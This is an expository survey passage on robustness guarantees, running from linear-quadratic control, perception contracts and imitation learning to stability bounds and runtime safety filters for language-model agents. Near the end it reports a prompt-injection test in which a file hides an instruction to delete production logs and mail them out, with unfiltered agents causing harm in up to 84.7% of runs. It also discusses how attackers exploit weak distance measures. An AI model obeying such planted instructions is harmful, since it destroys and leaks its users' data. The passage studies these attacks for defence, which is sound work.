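For linear systems, theorists have worked out how fast performance falls as the model gets worse. The standard test problem is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which is the LQG problem with the whole state measured. In *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017) proposed estimating the model from a few trials, bounding its error ε, and designing a controller that accounts for both the estimate and the bound. In their experiments, this method stabilised systems that simple designs ignoring the error failed to stabilise.

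The alternative, certainty equivalence, is to design the controller as if the estimated model were exact. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved that this controller's cost exceeds that of the best controller for the real system by at most a constant times ε². The earlier bound for the robust controller is proportional to ε. Since ε typically shrinks like 1/√N with N samples, a hundred times as much data divides the certainty-equivalence bound by 100 and the robust controller's bound by 10.

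A one-state system shows both the quadratic cost and its limit. Let x⁺ = ax + u + w, where w is random noise, and let the cost be the average of x² + u². If the estimate of a is 1, the optimal controller is u = −0.618x. The table compares this controller's extra cost with that of a more cautious one, u = −x, when the true value of a is higher than 1.

| True a | Extra cost of u = −0.618x | Extra cost of u = −x |
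|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 24% |
| 1.01 | 0.013% | 23% |
| 1.10 | 1.5% | 14% |
| 1.30 | 20% | 2% |
| 1.50 | 137% | 1.4% |
| 1.60 | about 1,200% | 8% |
| 1.62 | no bound | 10% |

A model error of 0.1 raises the control cost roughly a hundred times as much as an error of 0.01, because the cost is flat around its minimum and a small mistake in the controller has only a second-order effect. This quadratic rule does not predict that the loop is unstable at an error of 1.62.

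If the designer knows only that a lies between 0.5 and 1.5, u = −x is the linear controller with the smallest worst-case cost, 2.7 instead of 6.2. If the estimate is exact, however, its cost is 24% above the optimum.

Mania and colleagues point out that the model error must be much smaller to guarantee stability with the certainty-equivalent controller than with the robust one. In this example, the robust guarantee applies for ε up to 0.076, while their main theorem requires ε below 0.0009. The actual loop tolerates an increase in a of up to 0.618, so both theorems are cautious, and theirs is extremely so. The theorems are more useful for showing how fast the cost grows with ε than for certifying a particular machine.

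A designer should therefore give up some performance for robustness when uncertainty is moderate, but trusting the model performs better when there is plenty of data. One of the robust procedures from 2017 makes this switch automatically. It guarantees only stability, and once ε is small enough, its robustness constraint has no effect and it returns the certainty-equivalent controller.

### Cameras as sensors

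For a camera, the unknown part is the map from image to position. Dean and colleagues assume that the vehicle's own dynamics are linear and known. They train a perception map, estimate its error slope, and then design a controller whose gain from perception error satisfies the consistent-radius condition. A controller that reacts weakly to the camera is less sensitive to perception errors, but it follows the path less closely, which also takes the vehicle away from the training data.

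The experiments used synthetic images of a moving white circle and dashboard images from the driving simulator CARLA. The CARLA tests used two perception maps, a neural network trained on about 30,000 images and a visual odometry system that compares each image with roughly 200 reference images. Across 200 runs per controller, the robust controllers stayed near the training data, while standard designs that treated the perception error as ordinary sensor noise drifted away from the data until perception failed. The vehicle was a simple model with independent motion in two directions, so the results support the mechanism more than any claim about real cars.

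*Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020) assumes that the perception error is at most a fixed ε while the output stays within a radius r. Its design problem then requires the planned motion, plus the effects of waypoint changes and perception error, to fit inside r. If the gain from perception error to output is 4, an error of 0.05 takes up 0.2 units of that radius.

A perception contract handles errors that vary with the state by mapping each state to a set of possible perception outputs. The set must contain the network's actual outputs in the stated environment, but be small enough that the vehicle stays in its safe region whichever output in the set occurs. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), earlier work built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing, and used them to prove properties such as a car never leaving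 its lane. These proofs are rigorous if the contract holds, but whether it holds for unsampled images is still an empirical question.

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses both the data and the safety requirement to refine the contract. The paper applies this method to an aircraft landing on a runway (6 state variables) and a drone flying through gates (12 state variables). The analysis gives the conditions under which each manoeuvre is safe, and it can also find conditions that may break the guarantee, such as a sun low on the horizon. An operator can then avoid automatic landings at those hours.

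The controller doesn't have access to the true state during operation, so it can't look up the contract's error bound for that state. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) therefore learns a map from the perceived value to a bound on its error, which the controller can use directly.

### Copying an expert

Behaviour cloning trains a controller to reproduce an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations. The imitator's run is then a run of the expert's loop with the copying error e as a disturbance at the input. If the expert's loop is incrementally ISS with exponential decay, two runs from the same start satisfy

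distance at step t ≤ C (|e(t−1)| + ρ|e(t−2)| + ρ²|e(t−3)| + …), with ρ below 1.

The sum is at most C/(1−ρ) times the largest error. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9 the gain is 10, so an imitator whose copying errors are at most 0.01 stays within 0.1 of the expert. This holds for a task of any length because the effect of each error decays over time.

This holds only if e stays small at the states the imitator visits, but training measures e at the states the expert visited. If the difference between the two controllers has slope S away from the demonstrations, the consistent-radius condition requires 10S < 1. A low training error does not bound S in directions the expert never explored.

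Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, turned this gap into an impossibility theorem. Its core is a pair of linear systems. With their parameter set to 0.4, the first is

x₁⁺ = 1.4x₁ + 0.6x₂ + u₁ and x₂⁺ = −0.6x₁ + 0.2x₂ + u₂,

and the second is

x₁⁺ = −0.9x₁ + 0.6x₂ + u₁ and x₂⁺ = 0.2x₂ + u₂.

Both are stable without any control. The first expert uses u₁ = −1.4x₁ − 0.6x₂ and u₂ = 0.6x₁. The second uses u₁ = 0.9x₁ − 0.6x₂ and u₂ = 0. Each expert drives x₁ to zero in one step.

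If all the demonstrations of these systems start with x₁ = 0, x₁ stays at zero, and both experts apply u₁ = −0.6x₂ and u₂ = 0. The recordings are identical, so the learner can't use them to distinguish the two systems. A smooth imitator that matches them behaves near the origin like u₁ = cx₁ − 0.6x₂ for some number c. Each step multiplies any small error in x₁ by 1.4 + c in the first system and by c − 0.9 in the second. Stability requires c below −0.4 in the first and above −0.1 in the second, so no c works for both. The best compromise, c = −0.25, lets the error grow by 15% per step in each. After 50 steps, an error of 0.001 has become about 1.

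The first system would have been stable with no control input, because the term 0.6x₂ stabilises it. The imitator has learned to cancel that term without learning the other half of the expert's behaviour.

The full construction adds a nonlinear region where the learner has to estimate an unknown function, and this estimation guarantees a small initial error in x₁. For every algorithm in a certain class, the theorem then gives a problem where the deployment error is at least proportional to 1.05^H times the achievable training error, where H is the number of steps. This factor is about 17,000 for 200 steps, though the growth stops at a ceiling that depends on the smoothness of the learned controller. The class contains every algorithm that returns a smooth, memoryless controller whose randomness, if any, doesn't depend on the state, regardless of how the algorithm uses the demonstrations.

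A second theorem removes the restriction on the controller. If the system may be unstable on its own, errors can grow like 2^H for any algorithm that learns only from expert demonstrations.

These are worst-case results, so they don't imply that a given robot will fail. They also assume that the learner has no model of the dynamics. With a known model, the learner could consider only controllers that stabilise it, and Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors don't compound when the learned loop is itself incrementally ISS. In their simulations of the hard system, deployment error rose during training while validation error fell, so the usual practice of choosing the version with the lowest validation error would have picked one that performed worse in deployment.

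### Remedies for compounding errors

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analyse two remedies. The first is action chunking, in which the controller predicts a sequence of actions and carries out several of them before measuring the state again. If the system is incrementally ISS without feedback, deviations fade during each chunk. For example, if a new plan can enlarge a deviation fivefold and the system then shrinks it by 10% per step, chunks of 16 steps are enough to offset the enlargement, because 5 × 0.9¹⁶ is below 1.

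Under their assumptions, the total squared error over the run is at most a constant times the squared training error, however long the task. Predicting a long sequence and using only its first action doesn't help, because the imitator still reacts at every step. Executing the predicted actions in chunks is harmful when the system is unstable on its own, as their simulations of a running robot confirmed. Chunking suits robot arms better if a fast inner controller tracks the commanded positions, since that controller stabilizes the arm.

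The second remedy changes the data by adding random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations while recording the actions the expert intended. In the pair of systems above, noise on u₁ would push x₁ away from zero, and the expert's response would reveal which of the two systems the expert was controlling. The noise moves the state most in the directions where copying errors would also move it most, so the extra data covers the states where the imitator needs data.

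Adding noise to the expert's actions during demonstrations works for unstable systems if the expert's loop is incrementally ISS and everything is smooth. The error bound then grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of exponentially. In the experiments, training on the noisy actions instead of the intended ones was catastrophic. Some demonstrations must also stay free of noise, or the data will cover the expert's normal path poorly. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behaviour cloning also avoids exponential growth when the expert's own data is spread widely enough.

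Stability may only partly explain why chunking works. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compared chunking with a delayed controller, which picks a new action at every step but bases it on an observation several steps old. The table gives success rates in percent on simulated manipulation tasks.

| Tasks | One action at a time | Chunks | Delayed |
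|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 |

Older observations help because the robot had drifted less when it made them. For systems where deviations need not fade, Lazzati and colleagues prove the same bound for chunks and delays of k steps, a growth factor of (k+1)^(H/k), compared with 2^H in the worst case for acting on the current state. Chunks and delays also let a controller copy human pauses, which a controller without memory can't time. On Robomimic, chunking keeps an advantage, which they attribute to averaging, because the controller learns to predict each action from many different past observations.

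In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) added a small error to one action at many points in twelve simulated manipulation tasks, replayed the remaining actions unchanged, and measured whether the deviation grew or shrank, usually over 24 steps. Most cases were too small or too noisy to classify. Among the rest, the deviation grew more often than it shrank, and letting the controller replan at every step rarely turned growth into clear decay.

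This counts against relying on the chunking theorem for these tasks, but it doesn't refute incremental ISS, because the constant C allows a deviation to grow at first and Goyal found that most of the growth comes early. A designer who wants to use the theorem should measure C and ρ on the actual robot, over a window long enough to see the decay.

### Distribution shift and monitoring

All these error bounds describe the conditions under which the data was collected. If the conditions change, the gain is still correct, because it depends only on the known part of the loop, but the error bound it multiplies is wrong. Suppose a low sun triples the constant part of the camera's error in the earlier example, from 0.05 to 0.15. The gain is still 4, but the consistent radius rises from 0.33 to 1. If the designer checked the error's slope only within a radius of 0.5, the guarantee no longer holds.

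Dean and colleagues note that a statistical bound from old runs doesn't carry over to a new controller, because the new controller visits different states from the one that collected the data. The consistent-radius argument covers this shift because its error bound holds for every state within the radius, but it doesn't cover a change in the light, the road or the camera. A conformal bound covers neither kind of change, so the designer has to collect new held-out runs after every redesign.

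*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) argues that pre-deployment measures are often not enough for systems that rely on learned perception, and surveys monitors that check for faults at run time. The faults a monitor can detect depend on which component is learned.

When a learned dynamics model predicts a state that can be measured, the monitor can compute the disturbance at every step as the difference between the predicted and measured next states, and compare it with the assumed bound. With a 95% conformal bound, about 5 in 100 runs should exceed the bound even without a shift, but 15 in 100 would be strong evidence of one.

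A camera's error is harder to detect because the true position isn't available. Comparing each reading with the position predicted from the previous one catches sudden jumps but can miss a constant offset. If the camera always reports a car 0.3 m too far left, successive readings agree, but the controller holds the car 0.3 m too far right. Only an independent measurement, such as satellite positioning, would reveal the offset.

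The consistent radius also provides an alarm threshold. If the assumptions hold, the state in the earlier example never exceeds 0.33, so a reliable measurement outside that radius proves that some assumption has failed. But the warning may come late. If the error jumps to 0.2 while the state is at 0.33, the state reaches 0.45 after one step and 0.54 after two. The slope bound was checked only up to 0.5, so the monitor has one step to hand over to a fallback controller, which must be able to recover from 0.45 without the camera.

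## What AI systems without a physical model would need

The learned parts in the last section belonged to machines whose other parts followed known equations, and those equations supplied a gain. A language model that edits files or answers customers has no such equations. It reads and writes text, and it acts on a file system, a company or a person. Many language models now work as agents, which choose an action, receive the result and repeat until the task is done. Other systems plan by testing actions in a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the results of each action.

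A graded guarantee for any of these systems would need five things:

1. A distance on inputs and a distance on outcomes, where the second grows with the harm done.
2. A finite gain from the first distance to the second, small enough to be useful.
3. Feedback that corrects errors, so that they fade over a long task.
4. A bound on the deviations that will really occur.
5. A rule for combining parts, such as several agents, or an agent and its tools.

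### Distances that track harm

In the room, degrees measured both the deviation and, roughly, the discomfort. Text has no unit that measures both the size of a change and its harm. In the instruction "delete the originals after the backup finishes", replacing "after" with "before" changes only one word but may destroy the only copy. A careful paraphrase can change nearly every word and do no harm. If distance is the number of changed words, a bound that covers even one changed word must therefore allow for losing the files.

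Some researchers use distances that track meaning more closely. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) turns each text into a vector and calibrates the similarity between vectors to match human judgement. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) compares the probabilities a model assigns to each next token (a word or piece of a word) with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1. Neither distance measures consequences. People may judge the "before" and "after" instructions to be very similar, and two harmless replies can differ greatly in their token probabilities.

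Outcomes are easier to measure if the designer can specify the harm in advance, because the probability of that harm can then serve as the distance. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) use this approach to obtain the graded guarantee described below for agents that call software tools.

### The gain of a transformer

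Most language models are transformers, which are built from attention layers. In each one, a token's output is a weighted average over all the tokens, with weights that depend on dot products between them. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim and colleagues, 2020) proved that standard dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant.

An example with three tokens shows why. Let the tokens be the numbers t, R and −R, and let the first token's output be the average of all three, with each token x weighted in proportion to exp(tx). At t = 0 the weights are equal and the output is zero. A small increase in t moves weight from −R to R, and the output changes at the rate (1 + 2R²)/3. This rate is 1 for R = 1, 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100, so the gain is unbounded unless R is bounded.

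Limiting the inputs restores a finite bound, as limiting the region did for the thermostat. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) collects several such local bounds, which grow with the length of the text and the size of the inputs. A language model also has a finite vocabulary and reads a limited amount of text, so it has finitely many possible inputs. A largest ratio must therefore exist, but its size is a practical problem.

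In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) kept transformers within a stated Lipschitz bound throughout training. After each training step, they limited how far each weight matrix can stretch a vector. An ordinary transformer adds each layer's output to its input, which can double the bound at every layer, so they used a weighted average of the two instead. The table gives each model's accuracy at predicting the next token in text held out from training.

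| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare, 2 million parameters | below 2 | 60% |
| Internet text, 145 million parameters | 10 | 21.2% |
| Same size, looser limits | 10^110 | 36.5% |
| Same size, loosest limits | 10^264 | 39.5% |
| Same size, conventional | none | 39.4% |

The constrained model matched the conventional one only with a bound of 10^264, and it needed four times as much training text. Such a bound is useless, though it probably greatly overstates the true constant because it multiplies the worst case of every layer. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value in that model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the conventional one.

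Even a bound of 10 limits only the effect of tiny numerical changes, such as rounding, and does not rule out any change of answer when someone changes a word. Each token enters that model as a vector of size at most 1, so replacing one token can move the input by 2, and the bound then lets the output scores move by 20. The model's other settings should already keep any two sets of scores within 16 of each other, which is a tighter limit. Research on these models continues, including theoretical work such as *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026).

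For an older kind of network, a proof is available. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward, which a "forget gate" shrinks at each step. *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (2025) proves ISS and incremental ISS for LSTMs with bounded inputs, using only their weights. For ISS, a two-by-two matrix for each layer must have a spectral radius below 1. One row of that matrix is a multiple of the other, so the condition reduces to

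f + i·o·U < 1,

where f, i and o are the largest values that the forget, input and output gates can take, and U is the size of the recurrent weights. With f = 0.8 and i = o = 0.9, U has to be below 0.25.

The condition makes earlier inputs lose influence over the network's state, which is why its errors fade. A transformer can give the first token of a long document as much weight as the last. This helps it retain instructions, but an early mistake may not fade at all.

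### Whether the loop corrects its errors

A language model's own output becomes part of its next input, so it always works in a loop. Whether that loop corrects errors is a separate question. Suppose a model reviews its answers repeatedly. Let a be the share of correct answers, k the chance that a correct answer survives a review, and c the chance that a review repairs a wrong one. Then

a⁺ = k a + c (1 − a).

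*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives this equation and finds that k and c stay nearly constant from round to round for Llama3-8B-Instruct. Accuracy approaches c/(1 − k + c), and its distance from that value is multiplied by k − c each round. With k = 0.95 and c = 0.2, the loop is contracting and accuracy settles at 80%. The loop is also contracting with k = 0.8 and c = 0.1, but accuracy settles at 33%, so a model that starts at 60% falls to 52% after one review and 46% after two.

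In *CyberCorrect* (2026), asking a model to try again lowered accuracy after the first round. Correction worked better with a component that diagnosed the type of error, and performance fell by 7.4 percentage points without it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) argues that models can do little to correct themselves without outside evidence. It also suggests that stronger models make deeper errors that are harder to correct. An outside check, such as running a program's tests, gives an agent this evidence, as a thermometer does for a thermostat.

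Dongre and colleagues write down a bound for long conversations that looks very much like ISS:

|D(t) − D*| ≤ λ^t |D(0) − D*| + (ε − r)/(1 − λ).

D is the divergence from the reference model, D* its equilibrium, ε the largest random disturbance and r the average strength of reminders about the user's goal. In the experiments, which lasted about ten turns or fewer, divergence levelled off instead of growing. Reminders lowered one model's estimated equilibrium from 20.4 to 17.6.

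The reminders did help, but the bound is unproven, and Dongre and colleagues call it "interpretive". When r is larger than ε, the right-hand side eventually becomes negative, so it can't bound an absolute value. Their evidence for a restoring force is that D tends to fall after it has been high. Pure noise would also produce this pattern, because even if D were independent from turn to turn, its change would have a correlation of about −0.7 with its current value. Their evidence also covers only a few turns, so it doesn't show what happens after hundreds.

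A gain measured in one conversation does not carry over to another. In the experiments in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, the prompt's design determined whether repeated rewriting settled down or kept drifting.

### How errors in a world model affect value

The simulation lemma, known in reinforcement learning for more than twenty years, gives a graded bound for a planner with a world model. It compares how well the same policy (a rule for choosing actions) performs in the real world and in the model.

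Let each step pay a reward between 0 and 1, and let a reward t steps ahead count 0.99^t as much as one now. The total value then lies between 0 and 100. Write V(s) for the real value of the policy from state s, and V̂(s) for its value in the model. P and P̂ are the real and modelled probabilities of the next state, and e is the largest total absolute difference between them, Σ|P̂ − P|, for any state and action. The immediate rewards are equal, so

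V̂(s) − V(s) = 0.99 Σ P (V̂ − V) + 0.99 Σ (P̂ − P) V̂.

1. The first sum averages the differences in value at the next state, so it is at most D, the largest difference at any state.
2. In the second sum, the model moves probability e/2 from some states to others. Since V̂ lies between 0 and 100, this changes the average by at most 100·e/2.
3. Hence D ≤ 0.99 D + 0.99·e·100/2, and solving for D gives

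D ≤ 0.99·e·100/(2·0.01) = 4,950 e.

D appears on both sides, as in the small-gain argument, and the discount of 0.99 plays the part of a loop gain below 1.

The bound is 5 out of 100 at e = 0.001 and becomes uninformative by about e = 0.02, because no value exceeds 100. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives a tight bound that grows more slowly with e. One way to derive such a bound is to imagine the real world and the model running side by side with shared random draws. Their states diverge with probability at most e/2 per step, so they still match after t steps with probability at least (1 − e/2)^t. Summing the discounted rewards that can differ gives the last column.

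| Error e | Simple bound on the loss | Sharper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 0.001 | 5 | 4.7 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 33 |
| 0.02 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.1 | no information | 83 |

No better bound is possible without further knowledge. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 1 at every step forever, but in the real world the agent has probability e/2 per step of falling into a trap, after which it receives no reward. The loss then equals the value in the last column.

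So a model error of 0.001 per step can reduce the value by 5%, and even this accuracy is hard to establish from data. With the inequality that Baheri and Wei use for their estimates, showing e ≤ 0.001 with 95% confidence takes about 7.4 million trials of a single action with two possible outcomes. If one of the outcomes is a failure that the model rules out, 6,000 trials without a failure are enough. But both figures are for one action in one state, and a planner may need the same bound for thousands of state-action pairs.

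The model does not have to be equally accurate everywhere. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) states a version of the lemma, with a constant twice as large, that averages the error over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model. Averaging helps if the policy stays close to the states and actions the model was trained on. But a planner that searches for high predicted value may choose actions whose value the model overestimates. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress has to come from training the model differently, because a tighter analysis of the lemma would add little.

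### Guarantees relative to a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems around three components: a world model, a safety specification that defines acceptable outcomes, and a verifier. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it does not. This guarantee is relative to the world model, so what it implies for the real world depends on the model's error.

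The side-by-side argument gives the connection. If the verifier proves that the probability of harm within T steps is at most p in the model, the real probability is at most

p + T e/2.

This is a graded guarantee, but the second term can easily outweigh the first. Suppose p is one in a million over 1,000 steps and the model is off by e = 0.00001. The real probability of harm may then be as high as 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the verified figure. If the model leaves out an outcome, such as a new kind of failure, e includes the whole probability of that outcome. If the real outcome is always one to which the model gives zero probability, e is 2 and the bound is useless after a single step.

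The proposal calls for models that cover every effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more outcomes than can occur. Robust control proofs that hold for a whole set of plants do the same. If the set contains the real world, the term T e/2 disappears, but experiments alone cannot establish that the set contains it. The necessary detail depends on the specification and the use, so the proposal does not require a complete model of the world. It is therefore much more plausible for a system that controls access to a building than for a general assistant.

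### Counting errors in software

Programs jump between separate states, so computer scientists often count errors where a control engineer would measure their size. In their work on reactive synthesis, Bloem and colleagues look for a number k such that the program breaks its guarantees at most k times for each time the environment breaks its assumptions. With k = 3, a program that loses two messages may answer late six times, and after that it must always be on time. The rule forces recovery, but it counts a slightly late answer the same as a disastrous one.

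An agent with a memory can easily have no such k. Suppose it misreads one email and writes "the customer has agreed to the refund" in its notes. Every later decision may rely on that note, so one misreading can lead to an unlimited number of errors. If the agent checks its notes against the original emails every ten steps and always corrects the mistakes, it makes at most about ten errors for each misreading.

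Rungger and Tabuada, whose bound measures the size of errors, also give a design method that starts with a simplified, finite version of the system. The designer proves the bound for this version, then constructs a relation between its states and those of the real system that ensures the bound holds there too. Relations for separate components can be combined into one for the whole system. For an agent, the difficult step is finding a finite version that leaves out nothing important.

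### Certifying what surrounds the agent

Baheri and Wei build such a finite version and place a filter between the agent and its tools. They never analyse the language model. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Describe the situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write and whether it is in a protected directory. Sort the possible tool calls into types, and include one that stops the task and hands it to a person.
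2. Estimate from logs how likely each call is to lead to each new situation, and surround each estimate with all the probabilities that the data cannot rule out. If there is too little data, allow every listed outcome with any probability.
3. Compute the largest probability that permitted calls lead to harm within T steps, whatever calls the agent chooses and whichever of those probabilities are true.
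4. Forbid calls until this figure falls below a chosen limit.

Step 3 covers every possible choice of calls, so the bound still holds if the language model is replaced by another. The bound assumes that the next situation depends only on the current facts and the call. If earlier history can also shift the probabilities of the next situation, by at most η in total absolute difference, the risk rises by at most Tη/2.

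In a grid world where the researchers knew the true probabilities, a filter with a certified risk of at most 7.2% had a true worst-case risk of 0.9%. They then built a filter for a small simulated file system, using the logs of a scripted agent that had never caused an accident. This filter blocked the calls that could lead to harm and forbade only 4.2% of the combinations of situation and call. A rival filter that treated the estimates as exact certified zero risk, but an adversary caused harm in every trial.

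The same filter was tested on the scripted agent and on three small language models, each at two settings. In about 30% of the runs, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. The agents caused harm in up to 84.7% of runs without the filter and in none of the 1,050 runs with it. For one model, the filter also raised the success rate from 3.3% to 38.7%. When the filter blocked a premature call, the model went back for the confirmation it had skipped.

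The assumption about history is the weak point. A task lasts at most ten calls, so η must be below 0.01 to keep the added risk under 5 percentage points. The estimate from the logs was 0.08. This is compatible with no dependence, because randomly shuffled data can give up to 0.20, but a true value of 0.08 could add 40 percentage points to the risk. Baheri and Wei state that their test can refute a choice of facts but never certify it. The filter also does not cover harms outside those facts, so it would let an agent with the right permission and confirmation write a file full of mistakes.

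*Stable Agentic Control* (Prinos, Brush and colleagues, 2026) proves ISS for agents that configure a company's cyber defences, with an intelligent attacker as the disturbance. The proof checker Lean confirmed the Lyapunov function. The language models can choose only from a finite catalogue of actions. As with the file system, the proof concerns the catalogue and the tools, so it covers any controller that chooses from the catalogue, even a poor model. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the controller, the attacker's expected payoff was 59% lower than with a greedy rule. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 chose worse actions but stayed within the same bounds.

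### Where other proofs get their gain

Several recent papers apply ISS more directly to language models, and most of them assume the gain. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys systems in which a language model occasionally adjusts the settings of a fast conventional controller. The gains multiply as for any components in series, so an error of size d in the settings causes a long-run deviation at most proportional to d. This reasoning is sound once d has a bound, but Du and Chan call it a design template, not a theorem, and consider finding that bound the field's most important open problem. A model can assign high probability to the wrong settings, so its probabilities don't reveal the size of its errors. A designer can bound d by restricting the settings to a safe range, but the bound is then as large as the range.

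In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026), a control loop settles more slowly whenever the agent adapts its parameters, switches controllers, waits for a tool or changes its goals. The loop stays stable if its settling rate remains positive after these reductions. In one example, the theory requires an average of at least 1.3 seconds between switches, and the simulated loop became unstable at around 1.2 seconds. That loop was a linear system with two states and no language model. Eslami and Yu assume the Lyapunov functions and all the constants, set the term for ambiguous language to zero, and acknowledge that the constants may be hard to verify for language models. Their theorem also omits external disturbances, so it proves stability but gives no bound graded by disturbance size.

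*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) steers a model's text with a barrier function and allows for an error of known size in the steering signal. It adds a buffer much like the one for the robot near the line, tightening the safety condition by the error's size times the steering channel's gain, which is again assumed.

*ControlJEPA* (2026) adds an ISS-like condition to training. The loss function penalises a model when V, a measure of the deviation in the model's internal state, violates V⁺ ≤ γV + τ. With γ = 0.9, this condition has the same form as the room's equation, so a model that always satisfied it would keep V to at most 10τ in the long run. But the penalty only encourages the model to satisfy the condition on the training data, and doesn't guarantee that it will do so on new text.

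### Combining several agents

When agents read each other's output, errors can circulate among them. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) compares a group of language models with a simple rule in which each agent mixes its original opinion with those of its neighbours. If no agent gives its neighbours a weight above λ, and every statement is within d of what the rule prescribes, the group stays within d/(1 − λ) of the rule's prediction. For λ = 0.8 and d = 0.05, this bound is 0.25.

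The proof is correct and holds even if the network changes at every step, but the contraction comes from the rule. Any departure from that rule by the language models is included in the disturbance d, which one can measure only after the conversation. A bound for the next conversation needs a separate argument that d will be no larger.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) models how a false claim spreads through a team of agents. The claim spreads at first if the rate at which agents adopt it multiplied by the network's spectral radius exceeds the rate at which they drop it. If the network matrix has a 1 wherever one agent reads another, the spectral radius is 4 for five agents who all read each other, 2 if four of them exchange messages only with the fifth, and 0 if each reads only the one before it in a chain. The fitted model reproduces the fast spread in highly connected teams and the slower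 spread in decentralised ones. But the rates are averages fitted to experiments, so they don't show how far the worst claim someone could introduce would spread.

*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) applies the spectral-radius test for networks of components to errors that pass between modules. The theorem takes the matrix of influences as given, but this matrix still has to be obtained for real language models.

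### Reasons for optimism and doubt

The best reason for optimism is that a guarantee does not have to depend on the language model. Both the file-system filter and the cyber-defence catalogue give bounds that hold for any model. The designer only has to understand the tools and the environment, which change more slowly than models do. Outside checks can also supply the correction that models lack on their own. The observed behaviour of transformers is much milder than their worst-case bounds, so better analysis may yet give useful local gains.

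These successes depend on a short list of harms and a short task. Nobody has a comparable list for an agent that negotiates, gives medical advice or manages employees. Long tasks are also harder. By the formula Tη/2, a task of 10,000 steps needs η below 0.00001 to keep the added risk under 5 percentage points, and nobody could establish that from an ordinary log. None of this work supplies all five requirements for general-purpose agents. Graded guarantees already exist for agents with a fixed set of tools and clearly defined accidents, though their main weakness is that someone has to justify the assumptions about the environment.

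Deliberate attacks do not need a separate theory. A worst-case bound holds for every disturbance up to the stated size, including one chosen by an attacker. The certificate of Baheri and Wei even covers an agent entirely under an attacker's control, as long as its calls pass through the filter. An attacker therefore has to exploit the distance measure or the size limit. If the distance measure is poor, the attacker can look for changes that count as small but have large consequences, like the one from "after" to "before". The size limit fails if nothing enforces it. Weather limits the strength of a gust, but an attacker can hide instructions of any length in a web page.

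A limit estimated from ordinary errors does not protect against an attacker, who can choose the rare inputs that exceed it. The designer has to enforce the limit instead, for example by controlling who can write to the files the agent reads and which tools the agent can use after reading them.
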